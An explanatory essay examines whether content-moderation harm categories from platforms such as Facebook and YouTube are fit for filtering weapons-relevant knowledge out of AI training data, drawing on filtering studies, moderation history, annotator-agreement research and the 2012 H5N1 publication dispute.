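# Are content-moderation harm categories fit for deciding which dangerous knowledge to keep out of AI training data?

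## What is decided when training data is filtered?

Training data filtering is the removal or down-weighting of text before an AI model learns from it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely filter out duplicates and private information. Some also filter out text that could teach their models to help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. To do this, they need a harm taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting text by the harm it may do. Many existing taxonomies come from the rulebooks of social media platforms, or resemble them. The term "moderation categories" covers both the platforms' own categories and the AI categories modelled on them. Platforms wrote their rules to judge users' posts, whereas a developer filtering training data has to decide what a model should learn from.

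### Pretraining, and why developers filter before it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments launched after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes how developers build a model. They first collect and clean text from across the internet. The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and when it is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the numerical settings, or weights, that produced the prediction. Anything that improves the predictions can leave a trace in the weights, including spelling, French grammar and virology, without anyone picking out facts for the model to learn. A later stage,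 post-training, turns the resulting "base model" into a usable product and, among other things, trains it to refuse harmful requests.

Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Users can often get round a refusal by rewording the prompt (a jailbreak), and people who have downloaded a model's weights can train the refusals away. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried acting earlier, by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. EleutherAI's plain-language account of the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, explains that a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject is unlikely to be much use to an attacker, even if jailbroken.

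### The choices for each document

In the pipeline that O'Brien and colleagues built, about 92% of the pretraining documents passed a filter based on a plain list of words, and the team removed the other 8%. Removing whole documents is simple, but it also discards whatever else they contained.

Down-weighting keeps a document but reduces its influence on training, for instance by showing it to the model once while other texts appear several times. Developers also give some texts more weight. O'Brien and colleagues did this with instructive and specialist text in the last part of training.

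A developer can also rewrite documents. The mildest form is redaction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering that removes or redacts personal data and "not safe for work" material, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for the future. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In one version of their method, the model processes a flagged token but is not trained to predict it. In another, a blank placeholder replaces the token. They work at this level because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents wastes good text. O'Brien and colleagues went further and had an AI model fill papers on biological threats with false information, but found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering the papers out.

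The remaining choice is to reserve a document for a restricted model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and vetted users a full one, since training the missing material back in is reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, so the developer can remove that part from the public version and leave it in the restricted one. O'Brien and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement, which keeps the material out of training and puts it in a database that the model may consult only when serving a trusted user. All of these depend on the developer keeping control of the full version or the database.

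### What a filter is made of

To make any of these choices at scale, a developer needs a category, a definition that labellers can apply, and a classifier. A classifier is a program that assigns each text to a category, usually with a probability. The developer also has to set a threshold, the probability above which it acts.

The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline illustrates these parts. Its category was "biothreat proxy knowledge", which is less dangerous knowledge that stands in for truly dangerous knowledge in an experiment. Using a proxy allowed the team to publish most of its methods. The team defined the category mainly by example, using 24,453 scientific papers assembled by the makers of WMDP. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone work towards weapons of mass destruction. From those papers the team drew up a list of roughly 6,000 telltale terms. Any document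 containing two or more of them could go on to a small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, which estimated the probability that the document belonged to the category. EleutherAI reports that screening over 400 million documents this way used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The second step is needed because the same word can have different meanings. In Rathi and Radford's example, whether "virus" belongs to virology or to computer security depends on the words around it. The choice of method also affects what a filter can remove. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use safety techniques for censorship, notes that keyword lists more easily remove specific facts or historical events, while classifiers built on language models can remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. These methods also work on subjects other than weapons, so only the choice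 of category limits a filter to weapons.

Setting the threshold involves judging how much damage each kind of mistake does. A false positive is harmless text wrongly removed, and a false negative is dangerous text wrongly kept. If a developer believes that one false negative does as much damage as 99 false positives, it should remove every document that has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, because at 1% the expected losses from keeping and removing a document are equal (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). This calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate and that somebody can quantify the damage, which is harder.

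Researchers try several filter settings. Rathi and Radford, who used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, varied the threshold so that the filter removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Stricter settings suppressed more medical knowledge but also made the models somewhat worse at everything else. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. Their models still did well on general tests, and EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is the more common worry. That conclusion rests on fairly small models and standard benchmarks, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways such benchmarks do not detect.

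O'Brien and colleagues write that drawing a precise boundary around unacceptable behaviour usually leaves grey areas, because knowledge is dual-use and harm depends on context. They acknowledge that they did not confront this problem, and they took an existing benchmark as their target. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about what happens once someone has drawn the line, but little about where to draw it.

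### A post and a training document

A moderator decides whether people should see a post. The post has an author and an audience, and its wording matters a great deal, because the same fact may be acceptable in a news report but break the rules in a threat. The decision affects one post, and if it was wrong, the author can appeal and the platform can restore the post.

A developer judging a training document wants to know what a model will be able to do after learning from it together with hundreds of millions of others, rather than deciding what people will read. The document itself may give little sign of those capabilities. Rathi and Radford recall that the 2019 language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages, though no single page would have looked like a French lesson. They admit that their own classifier has a related weakness because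 it finds text about a subject, including some that adds nothing to the model's capabilities, and can miss text that adds to them without containing any knowledge of the subject.

Tone also matters less in filtering training data than in moderating content. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, from propensities such as toxic language, which a model can display without any particular knowledge. To reconcile their results with less encouraging ones from filtering toxic text, they hypothesize that filtering can durably suppress knowledge but does much less against propensities. If they are right, filtering is least effective against the abusive language that moderation rules easily detect, and it may be most effective when it removes technical text with an inoffensive tone, such as a methods section.

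Mistakes in filtering are also harder to undo than mistakes in moderation, where a platform that wrongly left up a post can take it down the next day. If a filter removes useful science, the developer can put it back into the model only by further training. The developer can also supply passages containing the science when the model is used, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models make good use of them, but this does not change what the model has learned. Wrongly keeping dangerous text is even harder to correct. Methods for making a trained model forget tend to fail after a little further training by an adversary, and Bengio and colleagues note that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

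### Catastrophic risk, dual-use knowledge and uplift

Developers filter dangerous knowledge out of training data to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Catastrophes in this sense include a pandemic started by the deliberate release of a pathogen, but not a defamatory post, however much it hurts its victim.

Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Knowing what makes a molecule poisonous allows a drug designer to avoid poisons, but would also help someone look for them. Bengio and colleagues mention an early demonstration in which trivial changes turned a tool for reducing the toxicity of molecules into one for increasing it.

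Uplift is how much a tool or text raises a person's ability to cause harm above what they could do without it. If 10 in 100 untrained people complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 30 in 100 complete it with a search engine and a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift on that task is 20 percentage points. Researchers run comparisons like this, but often with harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because laws and treaties restrict work on real weapons. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the evidence as mixed. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, while a more recent one found that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help. Because these studies measure whole models, a developer still has to guess what a single training document contributes from its subject and level of detail, and so still relies on the harm categories.

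### Four tests of fitness

A taxonomy fit for choosing training data has to cover the dangerous material, since a filter cannot remove what no category describes. It also has to separate that material from useful science. It should rank material by severity, and its definitions must lead two competent people to label the same document the same way.

Knowledge to be removed is hardest to separate from knowledge in closely related subjects. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to keep biology, their models got slightly worse at biology and showed no loss in more distant subjects. A badly drawn category is therefore likely to do most harm to a model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences, which for weapons include vaccine research and toxicology.

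Severity matters because a filter applies the same threshold to everything in a category. If a "weapons" category includes both reviews of hunting rifles and work on making pathogens more transmissible, a threshold low enough to catch nearly all the pathogen work will also remove a great many rifle reviews. A higher threshold suited to the rifle reviews will let through pathogen work that could contribute to a catastrophe.

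Labels need to be consistent because a classifier trained on them learns their errors. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering markedly less effective. Human labellers seldom disagree at random, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

The tests also conflict. "Any text about viruses" is easy to apply and misses little virology, but it doesn't separate dangerous text from harmless text at all. "Text that would help someone make a virus more dangerous" separates them far better, but only an expert could apply it, and two experts might well disagree.

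### The International AI Safety Report on curating data

Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering is effective against some undesired capabilities and promising for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The difficulties they list are the cost of filtering very large datasets, errors, damage to data quality, the many languages of the web, and cultural biases in content moderation. In their assessment, filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. That is encouraging for filtering out weapons knowledge, though it is also hardest to separate dangerous knowledge from useful science in a broad domain.

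They also caution that whether data is harmful depends on context. The study they cite, by Sap and colleagues in 2022, examined how annotators' beliefs and identities affect what they label as toxic language. This is evidence about moderation, and it may not carry over directly to filtering dangerous knowledge. Two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive could easily agree that a paper explains how to grow a bacterium, and differ only on whether the explanation is dangerous.

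For dual-use knowledge, the relevant context is often who is asking. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. The user might be studying the subject, working on defences or planning an attack. A company running a chatbot can look for clues to the user's purpose. During pretraining there is no user yet, so a developer deciding whether to include a document decides for all future users at once, unless it reserves the document for a version of the model that only trusted people can use.

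## Where did the platforms' categories come from?

Social media companies wrote their moderation categories to keep their sites tolerable for users and advertisers, and revised them after scandals, new laws and outbreaks of violence. Facebook's history is the best documented, thanks largely to law professor Kate Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), which draws on interviews with the employees behind the rules.

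American law left the companies free to choose their categories. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private company may delete what it likes. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects platforms from civil liability for their users' posts, even if the platforms remove some posts. Federal criminal law and copyright law still apply, but most of the platforms' other rules were business decisions. Facebook makes money by showing people advertising, and it needs their trust to keep them on the site.

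### From a one-page list to a rulebook

Facebook opened in 2004 to students with Harvard email addresses. Its first terms of use let the company delete anything that might be offensive, illegal or a threat to members' safety, but had no rule on hate speech. The company added one in 2005, a ban on content that was "hateful, or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable", according to *Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023), a history of eight platforms' hate-speech rules written for the research project The Future of Free Speech.

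Klonick reports that a few dozen people worked from one page of things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", and took down whatever made them feel bad. YouTube's reviewers had a similar page in 2006, covering animal abuse, blood, nudity and pornography. Both pages listed things that viewers might not want to see.

This worked while moderators and users came from similar backgrounds. As Facebook spread and took on moderators in Ireland and India, it could no longer rely on a shared gut reaction. Dave Willner, who joined the moderation team in late 2008, and his supervisor Jud Hoffman produced a public policy, the Community Standards, and an internal manual of about 15,000 words. They tried to base the rules on what a moderator could see in a post. Willner's example was that you can tell people to delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes. For threats, a moderator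 checked whether a post gave a time, a place, a method and a target, and removed it if it gave any three.

A training filter also needs consistent definitions, but Willner and Hoffman looked for features that a moderator could recognise without specialist knowledge. Judging whether a microbiology passage would help somebody make a weapon requires such knowledge, so their method is of little help with it.

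### What prompted the revisions

The early rules reflected their drafters' American free-speech culture, but were always stricter than American law, which permits most hate speech. Facebook moved closer to European standards under public pressure and as European countries enforced their own speech laws. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, for example, required platforms to remove "manifestly illegal" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Klonick found little evidence of input from the Global South, where most of Facebook's users live.

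Violence prompted other changes. After a public outcry over terrorist material, Facebook set up a team to search for it. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of known images and videos, so that platforms can recognise copies when people upload them. From 2017 Facebook also banned support for organised hate groups. These measures dealt with propaganda and recruitment. Fingerprints suit propaganda videos, which supporters copy and repost, but are less suited to dangerous techniques, which can be described in many different ways.

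Klonick judges that bad press arguably influenced Facebook more than any other outside pressure. In September 2016 the company removed "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, and suspended the Norwegian writer who had posted it. The newspaper *Aftenposten* protested on its front page. Facebook gave way and promised to allow more newsworthy material even where it broke the rules. YouTube had been making similar exceptions for years. In 2007 it reversed another harmful removal, restoring a video of a brutal beating in a cell after journalists and protesters explained that an activist had posted it to expose abuses by the Egyptian police.

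Facebook kept its detailed manual secret. In May 2017 the *Guardian* published leaked parts of it on sex, terrorism and violence. A month later Angwin and Grassegger reported for the news organisation ProPublica that the rules protected white men from hate speech but not Black children, because Facebook's list of protected characteristics included race and sex but not age. They also reported that Facebook did not usually tell users which rule they had broken.

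Facebook published its full rules in April 2018, when users and regulators were increasingly wary of the company. The 27 pages contained little new policy, according to *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines* (Lev-Ram, 2018). Monika Bickert, who ran the policy team, told reporters that the definitions were so detailed because even people in the same room often define "bullying" or "threat" differently. Facebook also began letting users appeal the removal of some individual posts.

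A researcher from the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute in Hamburg, also observed the rule-makers. Kettemann and Schulz (2020) found in *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion* that Facebook's Product Policy team was responsible for developing the rules. They called this "no accident", since the rules and the platform are so closely intertwined. Facebook said in 2019 that its staff debated changes at a twice-monthly meeting, after consulting experts inside and outside the company. The fields of expertise it had mentioned a year earlier were hate speech, child safety and terrorism. Those fields suit a company whose product is a stream of posts, but specialists in them would not need to know how to read a virology paper.

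### The widening of hate-speech rules, and the retreat of 2025

Facebook's hate speech category grew over time. Its 2011 Community Standards listed nine protected characteristics, including race, religion and disability. By April 2023 it had added gender identity, caste and immigration status. It had also added age and occupation, but these count only in combination with another characteristic. In 2018 Facebook divided attacks on protected groups into three tiers, which it described as levels of severity. According to The Future of Free Speech, however, it banned all three and never explained whether it enforced them differently. Users could therefore learn little from the tiers about which attacks Facebook considered most harmful.

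Facebook added "harmful stereotypes" to its definition of hate speech in August 2020 and banned Holocaust denial that October. In July, more than 1,200 businesses and civil society organisations had joined Stop Hate for Profit, an advertising boycott of the company. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had previously opposed a ban on Holocaust denial, but said data showing a rise in antisemitic violence had changed his mind. The timing suggests that advertisers also influenced the changes, but Mchangama and colleagues mapped them without testing their causes.

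Mchangama and colleagues found that the average number of protected characteristics across the eight platforms had more than doubled since 2010. Some platforms now list pregnancy, veteran status or being the victim of a major event. The researchers, whose project campaigns for free speech, argue that the rules go well beyond what international human rights law supports. But they studied the wording of the rules, which is better evidence that the rules became more detailed than that they became stricter. In 2005, Facebook already banned anything "otherwise objectionable", which allowed it to remove almost any post. Facebook also narrowed its rules at times. In 2021 it specified that hate speech meant attacks on people rather than on ideas or institutions. It also exempted satire after the Oversight Board, the independent body it had set up to review its decisions, overturned the removal of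 a political meme.

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, loosened its rules. Zuckerberg announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and drop restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, and he called the recent elections a cultural turning point towards free speech. Meta renamed its hate-speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and permitted some statements it had previously removed. It kept its automated searches for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and decided to rely more on user reports for the rest. A developer that had copied Facebook's hate-speech category in 2020 would by then have been using a definition Facebook had abandoned.

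### Instructions for weapons and other dangerous acts

Some of the platforms' rules come much closer to covering dangerous knowledge. By December 2008, YouTube was telling users not to post videos of "bad stuff", which included bomb making, cruelty to animals and smoking by minors, with no ranking among them.

The rules that Facebook published in April 2018 banned instructions for making or using weapons if the goal was to injure or kill people. These rules were already in force, so the ban must be older, though it is unclear when it began. That August, during a US legal fight over the right to publish blueprints for 3D-printed guns, Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook was removing instructions for making the guns. A spokesperson said the Community Standards already forbade such instructions. However, Facebook's help page on weapons dealt with private sales of guns, ammunition and explosives,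 and the company said it expected to update its policy.

The current rules are in Meta's *Violence and incitement* and *Restricted Goods and Services* policies and YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy*. The table summarises the parts on instructions.

| Company | Instructions for | The company removes them | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | making or using weapons | if the post states a goal to seriously injure or kill, or shows or simulates the result | non-violent purposes, such as self-defence classes and military training |
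| Meta | making or using explosives | by default | non-violent purposes, such as fireworks, video games and fishing |
| Meta | 3D printing of firearms or their parts | always | none |
| Meta | making or using high-risk drugs | by default | debate about legality, or about scientific or medical merits |
| YouTube | killing or severely harming people | if that is what the activity is meant to do | educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context |
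| YouTube | making explosives | if the device or compound is meant to injure or kill | the same |
| YouTube | hacking | if the intent is to steal credentials, compromise personal data or cause serious harm | the same |

Most of these rules depend on the poster's purpose. Meta leaves up a guide to making a weapon unless the post shows a wish to hurt someone. For explosives, the poster has to show a harmless purpose. Meta's rule on 3D-printed guns is closest to what a training filter needs, because it applies "regardless of context or poster" and so depends only on what the files would let someone make. But Meta lists that rule under restricted goods, among its rules on buying and selling.

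In June 2023, two months into Sudan's civil war, a Facebook user posted instructions for an improvised incendiary weapon and called for victory for the Sudanese army. According to the Oversight Board's *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan's Conflict* (2024), Meta's software removed the post after seven minutes for breaking the rules on violence and incitement. When the user appealed, a human reviewer found instead that it broke the rules on restricted goods. Meta wrongly told the user that the post was hate speech, and later returned to its original classification. Everyone who reviewed the post agreed that it should come down, so the confusion over categories did not affect what other users saw, but it would matter more in a training set for a classifier.

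The Board upheld the removal but asked Meta to define its exceptions more clearly. Meta replied in *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan’s Conflict* that it was streamlining its wording on weapons and explosives around "non-violent purposes". When the Board decided the case in February 2024, Meta's examples of acceptable posts about explosives included those with a "clear scientific/educational purpose". The current wording no longer mentions science, although a chemistry lesson would presumably still count as non-violent.

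### What the rules say about technical knowledge

Neither Meta's policy on violence nor YouTube's policy on dangerous content mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. General words such as "weapons" and "compounds" could cover some of them, but usually only when the post reveals a violent purpose. Meta separately bans attempts to trade in hazardous materials, which would cover selling a toxic chemical but not explaining how to make one.

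The companies' broader lists of categories do not fill the gap. Under violence and criminal behaviour, Meta's *Facebook Community Standards* has headings for incitement, dangerous individuals and organisations, coordinating harm, restricted goods, and fraud. YouTube has a heading for medical misinformation, so it sometimes judges scientific claims, but it does so to find false ones, whereas instructions for a weapon are dangerous when they are accurate.

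Elsewhere in these rules, a scientific purpose is mostly a reason to leave a post up. Suppose a researcher posts a paper describing how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The paper contains no threat, sales offer or stated wish to kill, and its scientific purpose is obvious. On a literal reading of the rules above, both companies would probably leave it up, though either could make an exception for a case this serious. That is defensible for a platform, because the paper's readers could probably find it elsewhere and most of them mean no harm. A developer that built a training filter from the same rules would also keep the paper in the training data.

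The scientific exception also depends on how the material is presented. YouTube advises people who post risky material to make sure the video itself includes basic facts, several points of view and a clear warning against imitation. The warning may well discourage a viewer, but a language model trained on the transcript would learn to predict the procedure as well as the warning.

### What the categories were built to judge

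Facebook's own figures suggest that its categories work best when a violation is visible in the post itself. In the third quarter of 2019, according to Klonick, the company found 98.4% of the nudity and sexual content it acted on before any user reported it, and 98.6% of the graphic violence. The figure was 80.2% for hate speech and only 16.1% for bullying and harassment. These percentages leave out violations nobody noticed, so they overstate how much Facebook caught. The differences still make sense, because nudity is visible in a picture, but bullying depends on the history between two people, which may not be clear from a post. The danger of a technical passage also depends on things outside it, such as what its readers already know and what else they can get hold of.

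Judging a threat also requires context, which platforms can often find. Meta may consider how well known the target is and what physical risks that person faces. A scientific paper usually has no target, so there is no comparable context to check.

A platform can use a visitor's internet address to hide a post in countries where it is illegal and show it in others. In 2006 YouTube agreed to block videos insulting the king of Thailand for viewers in Thailand, while leaving them up elsewhere. But technical knowledge is just as useful to an attacker in one country as in another.

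Both companies also limit who can see some material. YouTube can restrict a video of a dangerous act to adults instead of removing it, and Meta shows gun shops' sales posts only to people aged 21 and over. Developers could do something roughly similar by reserving restricted models for vetted users. But a platform can use a date of birth to decide who sees a stunt video, and that wouldn't help a developer judge what someone intends to do with a paper on pathogens.

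## Why do people disagree about where a category ends?

Moderators who accept the same rule often disagree about whether a particular post breaks it. The dispute may be about values (whether a platform should restrict the material at all), meaning (whether the rule covers the post) or facts (whether the post will cause harm). A clearer definition can settle a dispute about meaning, and better evidence can settle one about facts, but neither will settle a dispute about values.

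### Values, meaning and facts

The dispute over Facebook's 2016 removal of the napalm photograph was mainly about values. Both sides could see that the picture showed a naked child, but they disagreed about whether its historical importance mattered more. Facebook has since made this kind of weighing part of its policy. Bickert explains in *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards* that the company leaves up some newsworthy posts that break its rules, after weighing the public interest against the risk of harm. She gives no fixed weights, so two people who agree on every fact about a post can still reach opposite decisions.

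Facebook's rule on slurs produces disputes about meaning. The company removes slurs, but lets people use them about themselves or in an empowering way if the intention is clear. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026), a legal study of Facebook's hate-speech policy, quotes the policy's next sentence, "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content." A moderator who supports both the ban and the exception still has to guess which one covers a short post by a stranger.

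People disagree about facts when a rule depends on consequences. In early 2021 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the rules of 13 platforms. It found that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube banned false information only in special cases, such as when it was likely to lead to violence or disrupt an election. To apply such a rule, a moderator has to predict what people will do after reading a post, and the think tank noted that experts know very little about how platform content shapes beliefs and actions. Mark Zuckerberg has said that he changed his mind about Holocaust denial partly over this kind of factual question.

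### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which fix the result in advance, from standards, which leave it to whoever judges the case. Keydar and colleagues use the usual example of speeding. A rule bans driving faster than 50 miles an hour, while a standard bans driving at an unreasonable speed. Police can apply the rule the same way to everyone, but a driver doing 55 on an empty road breaks it and one doing 45 in thick fog does not. The standard gives sensible results for both drivers, as long as officers agree on what is unreasonable.

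Facebook moved a long way from standards towards rules. According to Keydar and colleagues, its hate speech section grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024, then shrank to roughly 1,300 in 2025. When the Carnegie Endowment compared platforms, Twitter's rules ran to 23,110 words and those of the messaging service Signal to 180. The think tank could not say which approach worked better against the organised manipulation it was studying.

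Keyword lists are the crudest rules, and they both flag harmless text and miss offensive text. A list that includes a slur for transgender people also catches posts about cars, where the same word is a technical term, while users who misspell an obscenity get past it. To address this, the *Deep Ignorance* filter followed its keyword rule with a language model that judged documents in context.

Keydar and colleagues argue that a language model enforcing a written policy in effect applies "rules by the millions", tiny distinctions that nobody wrote or can easily inspect. A developer could therefore publish an exact definition of dangerous text and still be unable to explain why its classifier removed a particular paper.

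### How often labellers agree

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues measured how much written instructions help. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
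| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The percentages flatter the labellers, because people agree some of the time by luck. Suppose labellers call 80% of posts harmless. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would still agree on 68% of the posts (0.8² + 0.2²). Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

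Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means labellers did no better than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. For the group that gave its personal feelings, chance agreement works out to about 67%. The group reached 74%, only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The short definition did not help at all, and people given one seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. That is discouraging for any harm taxonomy that explains each category in a line or two. Detailed guidelines worked much better, though they only made people consistent. Röttger and colleagues distinguish labelling done to survey what people believe from labelling in which people are trained to apply one chosen belief. A developer building a filter needs the second kind, so someone who knows the subject well enough to write the guidelines must first choose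 the belief.

This was also an easy task, with two labels. Agreement can be much lower when harmful material is sorted by type. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify videos. In the validation stage, agreement on the main subcategory of harm was 29%, or 54% if a match with a secondary label counted.

### Severity in different countries and groups

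In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful post. For each kind, people said how much they would fine the poster and how much Facebook should spend to remove the post at once. No two countries ranked the 66 kinds in the same order. Marijuana sales ranked 43 places higher in the country that took them most seriously than in the country that took them least seriously. For sexualised content about minors, the gap was 45 places.

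The countries agreed most about which material was least and most severe. Clickbait ranked last or second to last for severity in every country. The six most severe kinds of post in every country were dominated by a group the researchers called "mass scale harm", which includes terrorism and the sale of human organs. This gives some support to the idea that catastrophic risk is less contested than offence, although only about 100 people in each country rated each kind of post.

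The choice of scale also made a large difference. When severity was measured in money, Americans considered child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. The ratio was less than two when the same people rated how upsetting the posts were on a five-point scale. A taxonomy that grades severity from one to five could similarly make a pathogen protocol look only slightly worse than a guide to picking locks.

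People within a country differ too. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.483 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, while those who had witnessed it had 0.780 times the odds. If a comment would otherwise have a 50% chance of being rated toxic, the chance is about 60% for targets and 44% for witnesses. Definitions reduce such differences but don't eliminate them. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) found significant differences between 25 of 28 pairs of world regions, and smaller differences between regions when participants received a definition of offensiveness.

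*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) concludes that the search for one universal boundary is "inherently flawed", because harm depends on the viewer. People with a phobia of needles have reported that pictures of needles in vaccine news made them more reluctant to be vaccinated, though most readers would hardly notice the pictures. This argument is good for distress but applies much less to weapons, because a pandemic would kill people regardless of how they viewed the research paper that helped someone start it.

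### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

If almost everyone condemns mass killing, weapons knowledge ought to be easier to categorise than hate speech. Biosecurity experts had to test that idea in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted separate papers on H5N1 bird flu. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research.

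The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, first recommended that the journals leave out some of the details. It feared bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). A World Health Organization panel declined to support redaction in February 2012, according to MDedge's *controversy over h5n1 flu continues*. In March, after looking at revised versions of the papers and new, unpublished data, the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

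NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the reasons on each side. The majority considered the data "not immediately enabling" because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The minority considered Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling" because his viruses did appear to be both. They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations might improve monitoring of wild viruses, while the minority doubted that existing monitoring could make much use of them soon and worried that they would distract from more important mutations.

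All the board members wanted to avoid helping anyone start a pandemic, and even the recommendation to publish came with a warning to leave out anything that would let someone build a virus with both properties. The members therefore had much the same test in mind but differed on whether this paper failed it. That was largely a scientific question, yet six of the 18 specialists disagreed with the other 12 after reading the same manuscript and hearing the same briefings.

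The vote is an imperfect measure of what the board members believed, however. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports the objections of one member, Michael Osterholm. Officials had in effect ruled out giving the full papers only to vetted experts, so members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Some may have voted to publish because they disliked the only alternative. Osterholm also called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended.

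A second round of the argument began in 2014, after safety lapses at American government laboratories. Scientists worried about accidents formed the Cambridge Working Group, and defenders of the research formed Scientists for Science. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* describes the groups' positions as remarkably similar despite the fierce debate, and some scientists joined both. The article also mentions a journal that withheld the genetic sequence of a new botulinum toxin until countermeasures were available. So a document can leave a dangerous category when countermeasures become available, even if its text stays the same.

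### How far biosecurity experts agree

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) covers more ordinary cases than the H5N1 papers, which were unusually hard. In 2021, 18 experienced reviewers each assessed up to four student projects from iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Between 8 and 11 reviewers rated each project. For two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on a scale from very low to very high risk. The reviewers also estimated how much current synthetic biology research had the potential to be dual-use research of concern. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100%, even though they had the government's definition in front of them. Their ratings of the projects were no more uniform than those of 49 students.

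The reviewers also chose among eight precautions, ranging from extra training to stopping the project. Two reviewers of the same project agreed on roughly 60% of the precautions. Reviewers endorsed 2.4 of the eight on average. By a rough calculation, two people choosing at random at that rate would agree about 58% of the time, so the experts hardly did better than chance.

Greene and colleagues warn that their study may exaggerate how much reviewers disagree. They picked borderline projects, and iGEM's rules exclude the most obviously dangerous work. The reviewers also worked alone and could not question the students, whereas American institutions use committees of at least five people. Committees would probably be more consistent, but they can still miss a minority view. Two of eight reviewers wanted to stop a project that used insects to spread a protective virus among crops. If the same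 proportion of all experts would stop it, nearly a quarter of randomly chosen five-person committees would include nobody who wanted to (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24).

Some of the variation came from unclear terms. Students saw far more risk than experts did in a project to make the hallucinogenic drug psilocybin with bacteria. The researchers suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether producing an illegal drug counts as a dual-use risk, which a sentence in the instructions could have settled.

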